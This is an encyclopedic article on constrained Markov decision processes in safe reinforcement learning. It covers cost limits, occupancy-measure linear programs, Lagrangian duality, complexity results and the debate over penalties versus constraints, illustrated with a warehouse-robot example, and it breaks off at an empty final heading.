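# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning

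## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs, on average, within limits that a person has set. The reward might count parcels delivered or metres walked, and a cost might count collisions or seconds spent in a danger zone. The model comes from operations research and is now the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as covering problems where the agent must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints while it learns, once it is in use, or both.

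When the problem is small and we know exactly how the world responds to each action, a computer can find the best behaviour directly. Controlling robots with many joints and sensors is much harder, and a good deal of the research since 2017 concerns it.

### States, actions and reward

Every CMDP is built on an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). For a wheeled robot in a warehouse, the state s at each step might consist of the robot's position and speed and the locations of the shelves. The robot takes an action a, such as a certain push on each wheel, and the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on the robot's earlier history. Each transition also brings a reward R, which is a single number.

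A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. To compare policies one needs a single score, and the usual choice is the expected return,

J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything random: where the robot starts, which actions the policy happens to pick, how the world responds. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but in this infinite sum not including, 1. It makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

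In an MDP the task is to find the policy with the highest J(π). A reinforcement learning agent has to do this without knowing P in advance, so it tries actions and records what happens.

### Costs and limits

A CMDP adds cost functions and limits. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, there are m cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, each of which assigns a number to every transition just as the reward does, and m limits d₁, …, dₘ. Each cost has its own expected total, the cost return:

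J_C(π) = E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ],

where the subscripts inside the brackets now count steps, as they did for the reward. A policy is feasible if each of its cost returns is within the corresponding limit, and the feasible set is the collection of all such policies. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

More reward is always better, but a cost return of 3 is no better than one of 24 if the limit is 25. The problem can be solved only if at least one policy satisfies the constraint. If a manager sets the collision limit to zero in a crowded warehouse, there may be no such policy.

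How much unsafe behavior a cost limit allows depends on how the costs are summed. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei ran simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise. They set the limit at 25 and summed the costs of an episode without discounting, so a robot could be unsafe on 25 of the 1,000 steps, or 2.5% of the time, and still comply. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the weights on all the steps add up to 100, so the same limit would let a robot be unsafe on a quarter of its steps, if those steps were evenly spread.

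The limit also applies to the average cost across episodes. Suppose one robot brushes against a shelf on 25 steps of every episode. Another incurs no cost for 39 episodes, then spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in the danger zone. Both have an average cost of 25, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on expected cost equates rare severe trouble with frequent mild trouble. Other versions of the constraint cap the probability that an episode's total cost passes some threshold, cap the average over only the worst outcomes, or require safety at every step. The limit on the plain average is still the usual choice.

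A cost in a constrained Markov decision process need not concern safety. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that it may mark entry into an unsafe state, measure damage or track the use of some resource. If the person who writes the cost function forgets a hazard, the agent can stay within the limit and still be dangerous. Critics conclude that it is still difficult to state what people want, and that constraints only move this difficulty from the reward to the cost. Ray and his co-authors take the criticism seriously, but reply that a cost can be learned from human judgements, just as a reward can. They conjecture that a learned cost may also carry over better from task to task, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

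### From communication networks to safe learning

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), MDPs date from the late 1940s and the 1950s, when researchers used them for operations problems, typically managing an inventory over time. Constraints came soon after, and *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2021) traces the theory to Derman and Klein and credits Kallenberg with developing it for finite problems. Another early paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising a long-run average cost under conditions on how often the system visits each state and takes each action there.

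The standard reference, Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), covers a single controller with several objectives, who minimises one cost subject to upper limits on the others. Safe reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead, which changes only a sign. Much of the motivation came from communication networks. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that telephone calls had all needed roughly the same service, but a network that carries voice, video and data has to meet different requirements for each. Some networks made contracts with their users that guaranteed bounds on delay or on the share of data lost, and these guarantees have the form of constraints.

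Altman also showed that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, not on the time, though it may need to choose between actions at random. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find this policy.

Instead of using constraints, some researchers in safe reinforcement learning planned for the worst case, and others built risk aversion into the objective. In 2019, Ray and colleagues called the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies satisfy the constraints. They proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration, which means trying to meet safety requirements during training as well as at its end. Kushwaha and colleagues still described the CMDP as the prevalent formalism in 2026.

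### Policies as neural networks

A robot's state is a list of numbers, and its actions are usually numbers too, such as the force at each joint. In a board game, by contrast, a player chooses from a limited set of moves. "High-dimensional continuous control" refers to problems like the robot's when the lists are long. The simulated humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained had 102 numbers in its state and 10 in its action. Rounding each state number to one of ten levels would make the number of states finite, but there would be 10¹⁰² of them, far too many for any exact method that needs an entry for each state.

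Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The network's adjustable weights determine the policy. The network can be small; the humanoid's had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and roughly 9,000 weights.

Most algorithms in this field improve such a network with policy gradients. The agent acts under its current policy for a while and records the states, actions and rewards. From this record, the algorithm estimates the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise J(π) fastest. It moves the weights a small step in that direction, then repeats the process. The estimate is accurate only near the current policy, and a bad update can make the network's performance collapse, so many methods limit the size of each step.

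To judge an action, the algorithm must consider later rewards as well as the immediate one. A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s), called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Nobody knows these functions exactly for a humanoid, so the algorithm trains another network, called a critic, to predict them. In a CMDP, each cost has its own value functions, and a cost critic predicts how much future cost a state or an action will bring. Errors in the cost critic are more serious than errors in the reward critic, which slow learning, because they can lead the agent to treat a dangerous action as harmless.

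Algorithms also differ in which data they learn from. An on-policy method learns only from the current policy's latest experience, then discards it. An off-policy method stores old experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Ray and colleagues point out that a method that keeps no old experience and learns no model of its surroundings has to keep having accidents in order to learn from them. But even with old data, it is hard to predict how a new policy will behave from the records of a different one. A careful designer would want that prediction to check whether the new policy is feasible before the robot tries it.

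In 2017, Achiam and colleagues wrote that linear programming could solve finite CMDPs with known dynamics, but that "methods for high-dimensional control are lacking". This slightly overstated the gap, since there were already heuristic algorithms and methods that adjust a weight on the cost during training and, in theory, end with a feasible policy. But no method for continuous problems guaranteed that every policy during training would also be feasible. In 2022, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) still called deep safe reinforcement learning for such problems "a relatively new area".

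### Three ways to fail

An algorithm may produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. One can check by running the trained policy for many episodes and averaging the cost. If the limit is 25 and the average is 60, the algorithm has not solved the problem, no matter how much reward the policy earns.

An agent may also finish training within the limit after exceeding it for much of the run. This harms nobody in a simulator, but training a real machine this way could cause real harm. OpenAI released the simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues used, and its *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any. Ray and colleagues measure this sort of failure with the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by the number of steps. With their limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a run that complied on average from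 start to finish would have a cost rate of 0.025 or less. Their simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so even a run that met this standard could contain 250,000 unsafe ones. They acknowledge that a run swinging between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

The remaining failure is an agent that keeps its costs low without doing its task, such as a warehouse robot that hits nothing because it never leaves its corner. This is easy to overlook because the costs look excellent. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero, or an even stricter one, may ruin the reward. The same can happen under a generous limit if an algorithm learns to avoid danger before it learns to do its task. Comparisons that put safety first do not detect this failure by themselves. For example, one of the rules Ray and colleagues use to compare agents ranks every agent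 that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. That rule places the robot in the corner above one that delivers every parcel but breaks the limit with an average cost of 26, so the failure shows only in the first robot's near-zero reward.

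## A small problem solved exactly

Suppose a warehouse robot makes one delivery per episode and can take one of two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10, but it runs through a busy aisle where the robot brushes against something four times on average, so its expected cost is 4. The slow route earns 6 and has no cost. The manager has set the cost limit at 1.

A robot that always takes the fast route breaks the limit, and one that always takes the slow route earns only 6. The robot can do better than 6 within the limit by choosing at random. If it takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is 4p. The expected cost can be at most 1, so p can be at most 1/4. Since the reward rises with p, the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, with an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

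The robot then has no cost on three deliveries in four and an expected cost of four times the limit on the other. This is allowed because the limit applies to the average cost.

### The linear program

With a single decision, a little algebra is enough. Usually an action also changes which states the agent meets later, and the expected return becomes a complicated function of the policy. The way round this is to describe a policy by how often the agent ends up taking each action in each state. The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy is the discounted frequency with which the agent visits state s and takes action a there:

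x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, then

(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. Each cost return has the same form, with c(s, a) in place of r(s, a). Both are now plain weighted sums of the entries of x.

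Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure, since an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For every state s, the entries must satisfy a flow constraint:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and the last sum runs over all the pairs (s′, a′) from which the agent might arrive. Csaba Szepesvári shows in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that any non-negative numbers satisfying these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. The whole problem then becomes a linear program:

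maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to the flow constraint for every state s,

Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dᵢ for every cost i,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

(Kushwaha and colleagues leave the factor 1 − γ out of the cost constraints, which would loosen every limit a hundredfold with γ = 0.99.) Dividing each entry by the total for its state turns a solution back into a policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the formula as π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). If the total is zero, the agent never reaches the state, so its choice there doesn't matter.

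The robot has one state and one decision, so γ can be 0 and the program shrinks to

maximise 10 x(fast) + 6 x(slow) subject to x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 and 4 x(fast) ≤ 1,

with solution x(fast) = 1/4 and x(slow) = 3/4.

Occupancy measures also explain Altman's result that an optimal policy need depend only on the current state. A policy that depends on the whole history still has an occupancy measure, and Szepesvári proves that some memoryless policy has the same one. The argument requires the reward and the costs to share a discount factor. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that when there are many constraints with different discount factors, even checking whether a feasible policy exists can be NP-hard. NP-hard problems have no known algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

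### How much randomising is necessary

An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises and is optimal wherever the agent starts. With a cost limit, the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent is likely to start. The two-route robot loses one point of reward if it has to pick one route and stay with it. Its best policy at the fork also depends on how often it starts elsewhere. If half of its deliveries started beyond the fork, where only a cost-free path remains, it could take the fast route on half of the others, instead of a quarter, and still have an average cost of 1.

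The policy needs little randomising, though. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints (not counting the requirement that x not be negative). With |S| states and m cost limits, there are |S| flow constraints and m cost constraints, so at most |S| + m entries of x need to be positive. Each state that the agent visits has at least one positive entry, so at most m states need more than one, and the policy mixes actions only in those states. A robot with a million states and one cost limit therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

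*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the counting argument to conditional value at risk, an average over one tail of the outcomes, and again finds an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

### A price on cost

There is another way to solve the problem, and most of the learning algorithms build on it. Instead of forbidding costs above the limit, one charges for them. The Lagrangian of a CMDP with one constraint is

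L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d ),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a number that is zero or more. The agent pays λ for each unit of cost and gets back λd whatever it does. If a policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least as large as J(π). It follows that the dual function

g(λ) = the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies π

is never smaller than the reward of any feasible policy. This is true for every λ, and the dual problem is to find the λ that makes the bound as low as possible.

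For the robot, the fast route is worth 10 − 4λ after the charge and the slow route is worth 6. The refund is λ, because the limit is 1. So

g(λ) = max(10 − 4λ, 6) + λ.

| Multiplier λ | Fast route after charge | Slow route after charge | Best choice | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | fast | 8.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | tie | 7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | slow | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | slow | 8 |

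The function falls as 10 − 3λ until λ = 1, then rises as 6 + λ. Its minimum, at λ = 1, is 7, which is the reward of the best feasible policy.

The dual of the linear program gives the same result. It has one variable W(s) for each state and one variable λ for each cost limit. For the robot, the dual minimises W + λ subject to W ≥ 10 − 4λ and W ≥ 6, so the smallest feasible W for a given λ is max(10 − 4λ, 6). This W is the value of the robot's only state once the charge is applied.

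The multiplier is also the extra reward the robot can earn per unit of extra allowed cost. Here λ = 1, so if the manager raised the limit from 1 to 1.2, the robot could earn 0.2 more, for a total of 7.2, by taking the fast route 30% of the time.

It would be natural to conclude that one could set the charge at the right level in advance, as a fixed penalty, and train the robot on the adjusted reward as if there were no constraint. In this example that fails at every level. With any penalty below 1, the robot does best by always taking the fast route, and its cost is 4. With any penalty above 1, it always takes the slow route and earns 6. At exactly 1, every policy has the same adjusted reward of 6, because 6 + 4p − 4p does not depend on p. The policy with p = 1/4 is among the winners, but so is the one that breaks the limit on every trip. (Researchers disagree about how often this matters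 in practice.)

### When the dual gives the right value

In the example, the lowest upper bound and the best feasible reward were both 7, so the duality gap, which is the difference between them, was zero. The gap was zero even though the return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, and non-concave problems often have a gap above zero. For example, suppose a robot earns 10 if it pushes a crate twice in the same direction. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 10, but a policy that averages their probabilities chooses each push by a coin flip and earns 10 only half the time.

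*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is still zero, even with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes that the rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that it keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The second assumption is called Slater's condition. The slow route satisfies it, since its cost is 0 and the limit is 1.

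Their proof uses occupancy measures. Averaging the occupancy measures of "always left" and "always right", instead of their action probabilities, gives a policy that flips a coin only before the first push. After a push to the left it pushes left again, because "always right" never visits that state and so has no weight there. This policy earns the full 10. In general, averaging two occupancy measures gives another valid one, whose reward and costs are the averages of the originals. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, so each further unit of allowed cost brings no more reward than the one before. For the two-route robot, the function is 6 + d for limits d up to 4, and 10 for larger limits. By a standard theorem of convex analysis, concavity and Slater's condition together make the duality gap zero.

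Slater's condition also bounds the optimal multiplier. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that this multiplier is at most the reward lost by using the strictly feasible policy, divided by that policy's margin below the limit. For the robot, the bound is (7 − 6)/1 = 1, which is exactly the optimal multiplier. If the manager had set the limit to 0, no policy would have had any margin. The gap would still be zero, but every multiplier from 1 upwards would solve the dual, so an algorithm could keep raising the multiplier indefinitely and each value would still be optimal.

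The result depends on the theorem's assumption that the transition probabilities are fixed. When a policy has to stay within the limit for a range of possible dynamics, the duality gap can be above zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with an uncertain transition probability, in which the gap is above zero unless the upper and lower ends of its range coincide.

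### From the value to the policy

A zero duality gap means that the dual gives the correct optimal value, but it may not give the optimal policy, as the tie at λ = 1 shows. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the optimal multiplier is enough to find that policy. He argues that, in general, fixing the multiplier leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If no deterministic policy solves the original problem, any policy that does must tie in this MDP with one that doesn't. He compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who picks at random. Every strategy then has the same expected winnings, but only one is safe if the opponent is free to respond.

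The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues is about g(λ), the 7 in the example, although they presented their work as proof that Lagrangian methods converge to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) that their earlier kind of method produces good behaviour over time without producing a good policy at any particular moment. Their example is a robot that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much as possible in a third place. For any choice of weights on the two regions, the robot either neglects both or stays in one of them for good, or else all policies score equally.

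They proposed to keep adjusting the multiplier after training, while the robot operates. For the two-route robot, this would mean adding 0.1 × (cost − 1) to λ after each delivery, using the route's expected cost. A fast trip raises λ by 0.3 and a slow trip lowers it by 0.1. Once λ has climbed to about 1, the robot settles into one fast trip followed by three slow ones, which gives an average cost of 1 without choosing routes at random. The multiplier tracks how far the robot has exceeded its cost limit. In their test, a simulated agent had to monitor four regions of a square for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and a robot starting at λ = 0 would make four fast trips in a row. During training, when the policy has to be relearned each time the multiplier moves, the swings can be much larger.

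### What remains for neural networks

The zero-gap theorem is about the set of all possible policies, and a network with a finite number of weights can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore proved a second, weaker theorem. Suppose that for any policy there is a setting of the weights that matches it to within ε, in the sense that the action probabilities in each state differ by at most ε in total. Then the value of the dual falls short of the true optimum by at most

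( B₀ + λB ) ε / (1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are bounds on the size of the reward and the cost in one step, and λ is the optimal multiplier of a slightly stricter problem. If both bounds and the multiplier are 1 and γ is 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 2, in a problem where the return cannot exceed 100. An ε of 0.1 allows a loss of 20.

They illustrated this with an agent on a grid that had to cross a river by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they found the best policy exactly for each value of the multiplier, the gap nearly disappeared. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, it shrank more slowly. When they grouped neighbouring squares into single states, the gap widened as the groups grew, until the agent could no longer learn a successful policy.

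It is doubtful that real policy networks have a small ε, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. In most work the network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a bell curve over actions. Suppose the robot chose its route by steering angle, hard left for the fast route and hard right for the slow one. No bell curve puts a quarter of its probability at one end and three quarters at the other with nothing in between, so a robot with a bell-curve policy would often steer into the wall between the two routes. Adding more layers would not help, because the output would still be a bell curve.

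### How hard it is to compute

A finite CMDP with known dynamics can be written as a linear program, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that until recently, the number of arithmetic operations in the known polynomial-time algorithms could grow with the number of digits in the data. In 2020 Szepesvári listed as an open question whether finite CMDPs with a fixed discount factor have a strongly polynomial algorithm, one without that dependence. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in general, which settles the question because these CMDPs are linear programs. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a companion result, a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in certain two-player games related to MDPs.

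All of this assumes that the policy may randomise, which can be undesirable. A self-driving car that changes lanes at random is hard to trust, and a company would struggle to explain to a customer that their case was decided at random. But restricting the problem to deterministic policies makes it NP-hard.

Szepesvári sketches a proof based on a classic hard problem, which is to decide whether a map of N cities joined by one-way roads has a tour that visits every city once and returns home. The cities become states, the roads become actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. An agent on a complete tour leaves home every N steps, so its return is 1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ). Two constraints, a lower and an upper bound on the return, can require exactly this value. A deterministic policy satisfies both only if it follows a complete tour, so a fast way to find a feasible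 deterministic policy would also be a fast way to solve the tour problem. The proof doesn't cover randomised policies, which might reach the same return by mixing shorter loops with trips that never come home.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gave an efficient approximation algorithm for problems with a single constraint, settling a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The algorithm looks for the lowest-cost way to earn a required amount of reward. The two-route robot can earn a reward of 6 at no cost, but earning more requires the fast route, at a cost of 4. With a cost limit of 1, the best deterministic policy therefore earns 6. In larger problems, the agent carries the required reward from state to state and splits it among the possible next states. There are far too many ways to split it, so the algorithm rounds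 the required amounts to a manageable number of levels, which loses a small amount of reward.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extended this to deterministic policies under several expected-cost limits, to limits on the probability of a bad outcome, to mixtures of different kinds of constraint and to some problems with continuous states. The guarantee differs in that the policy earns at least as much as the best one that obeys the limits, but its costs may exceed those limits by a chosen amount ε. McMahan also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A user could stay within the original limits by tightening each one by ε beforehand, provided the tightened problem still had a solution.

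### Ten dimensions

The linear program has one variable for every pair of a state and an action. A modest machine might have a state of ten numbers and an action of one number. Rounding each number to ten levels gives 10¹⁰ states, 10¹¹ variables and 10¹⁰ flow constraints. Storing the solution at eight bytes per entry would take 800 gigabytes, and a table of the transition probabilities could have 10²¹ entries. Ten levels is also coarse, since it would give a robot's position in a ten-metre aisle only to the nearest metre. Using twenty levels for each state number would multiply the number of states by about a thousand.

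The flow constraints contain P, which a learning agent has to estimate from experience, so the agent would have nothing to put in the table even if a computer could hold it. For finite problems, there are guarantees on how much reward the agent will lose and how far it will violate the constraints while it estimates P. Zhou and colleagues point out that these guarantees get worse as the number of states grows. One of the bounds they list on total violation scales with the number of states to the power 3/2, which is a factor of 10¹⁵ for the machine above.

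Their own method avoids this by assuming that a short list of d hidden features of the state and action determines the probabilities of what comes next. The agent learns these features as it goes, and the bounds depend on d instead of the number of states. The total violation after K rounds, including violations from exploratory actions, grows at most like K^(3/4). The bound on the average violation per round therefore falls slowly, by a factor of ten for every ten-thousandfold increase in rounds. Safe rounds can also offset unsafe ones in that total, and Zhou and colleagues state that their theory does not guarantee the safety of each episode during learning. The bounds also grow with the number of actions, so they do not cover a robot with continuous controls.

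By contrast, there is only one multiplier per cost limit, whether the robot has two routes or, like the humanoid of Achiam and colleagues, a state of 102 numbers. We can adjust the multiplier without knowing P, just by running the current policy and measuring its cost. But each evaluation of g(λ) requires finding the best policy for the adjusted reward. That meant comparing 10 − 4λ with 6 for the two-route robot, whereas for a humanoid it is a full reinforcement learning problem, which a policy-gradient method solves only approximately.

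## Whether a penalty in the reward could do the same work

The warehouse manager could train the robot with a fixed penalty for each collision instead of a cost limit. This is simpler because standard software can do it and there is no multiplier to adjust. According to *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026), a weighted penalty is also the most common treatment of such requirements. Researchers disagree about whether a separate cost and limit add anything to a single well-chosen reward.

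### The case for a separate limit

Safety engineers try to keep a system away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and a limit on hazards expresses this aim directly. A designer who can use only a reward must decide how much progress on the task is worth one step in danger. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

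Suppose a robot chooses only its speed v, and on each delivery it earns 10v and has v² collisions on average. With a penalty of 5 per collision, its best speed is 1, and it has one collision per delivery. With a penalty of 4, its best speed is 1.25, and it has 1.56 collisions per delivery. If the company later doubles the reward for deliveries but leaves the penalty at 5, the robot doubles its speed from 1 to 2 and has four collisions per delivery, although nobody decided to relax the safety requirement. A limit of one collision per delivery would have needed no adjustment. Ray and colleagues want designers to state safety requirements separately from the task for reasons like this.

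"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. In a constrained MDP, the cost limit represents this point. A fixed penalty has no equivalent, so a robot will give up as much reward to avoid its third collision of the month as to avoid its three-hundredth. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate, has no standard equivalent either.

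### The reward hypothesis

The opposing view goes back to Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If he is right, a cost limit may be convenient but isn't needed to specify a goal.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári distinguishes two readings of the reward hypothesis. The first is that a single reward is enough for any problem we might give an agent. He thinks this is too limiting for problems with constraints, because even the best multiplier leaves ties between policies. The second is advice to work on single-reward problems first, and he largely agrees with it. A good method for such problems can also solve constrained ones if another procedure keeps readjusting the weights.

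Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where the prizes are histories, meaning records of everything the agent observed and did. Four of their conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
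- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it is still better after we dilute both with the same chance of some third lottery C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions guarantee that each whole history has a utility. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which serves as the discount for that step. They prove that a single reward can represent a goal if and only if all five conditions hold.

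Constrained goals can violate independence and continuity, and the two-route robot's goal violates both. With a limit of 1, always taking the slow route is better than always taking the fast one, which is infeasible. But if each option is mixed with three parts of the slow route, the first still earns 6, while the second becomes the feasible mixture that earns 7. The preference reverses, which violates independence. Continuity fails because this mixture is better than the slow route, but adding any further chance of the fast route makes it infeasible and therefore worse than the slow route. This means no blend of the mixture and the fast route is exactly as good as the slow route.

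Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could take this as an objection to the reward hypothesis or to cost limits. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that no sensible manager accepts an average of 1.00 collisions but rejects 1.01 whatever the benefit, so the limit must approximate a smoother preference, which a reward could express. That seems right when the manager is weighing scratched shelves against late parcels. It is less convincing when a regulator or a contract sets the limit, because the designer then has no authority to make that trade.

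### What a fixed reward cannot express

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. These include constrained problems and exploration in which an agent tries to visit all states as evenly as possible. The paper proves that for some of these goals, no stationary reward (one that stays the same over time) has the same set of optimal policies. As with the two-route robot, this is because some goals require the agent to randomise.

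The title of their paper is still fair, because a reward that changes during training is enough. They set up a game in which one player chooses the reward in each round, based on the agent's past behavior, and the other improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. A Lagrangian method is a game of this kind, with the multiplier setting the reward. With suitable algorithms for both players, the shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. But this guarantee is for the average of all K policies, so using it would require storing them and picking one at random for each episode. The proofs also cover only finite problems, not neural networks.

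Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to put the right one at the top. They argue that training in robotics rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too. They prove that if any single reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does. Their constrained ranking orders infeasible policies by how close they come to the threshold and feasible ones by reward. No weighted sum reproduces this ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

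The weaker standard is almost trivial to meet. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 when the agent takes the action that policy would take and 0 otherwise. But a designer would need to know the policy already to write this reward.

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of states. If the state included a running count of collisions, a reward could penalise only those after the twenty-fifth in an episode. Having fewer than twenty-five collisions would then not reduce the penalty further, but this threshold would apply to each episode separately, which is a different requirement from a limit on the average. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent loses, at worst, when a single reward only approximates the task.

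### When some penalty is enough

A penalty can still work in a particular problem. Suppose the two-route robot also has a middle route with a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. With a limit of 1, the best policy is always to take the middle route, and any penalty between 2/3 and 2 produces that policy. The designer still has to find a penalty in that range, but the range is wide.

If the middle route earned only 6.5, the earlier mixture of the fast and slow routes would be better, but no penalty would make that mixture the only optimal policy. If the manager also forbade randomising, the middle route would be the best allowed choice. No penalty would lead to that choice, because the fast route or the slow one would always have a higher reward after subtracting the penalty.

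The robot that chooses its speed is an easier case because it can adjust its behaviour smoothly. It doesn't have to mix policies, and exactly one penalty gives the permitted cost. Many continuous control problems are probably more like this than like a choice between two routes, which would help explain why designers so often find a tuned penalty sufficient.

A penalty can also apply only to the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. The two-route robot then maximises

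6 + 4p − ρ max(0, 4p − 1),

where ρ is the size of the penalty, and any ρ above 1 gives p = 1/4 with no tie. As *CSPO* (2026) explains, only certain penalties with a kink at the limit have this property. A smooth penalty, such as one on the square of the excess, typically becomes exact only as ρ goes to infinity. With the squared version, the robot exceeds its limit by 1/(2ρ), which is 0.1 for ρ = 5.

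A designer who uses this penalty formula is still solving the constrained problem, only by a different method, because the formula contains the cost limit. The formula also depends on the average cost over many episodes, so the designer cannot write it as a reward for each step.

### How hard the penalty is to find

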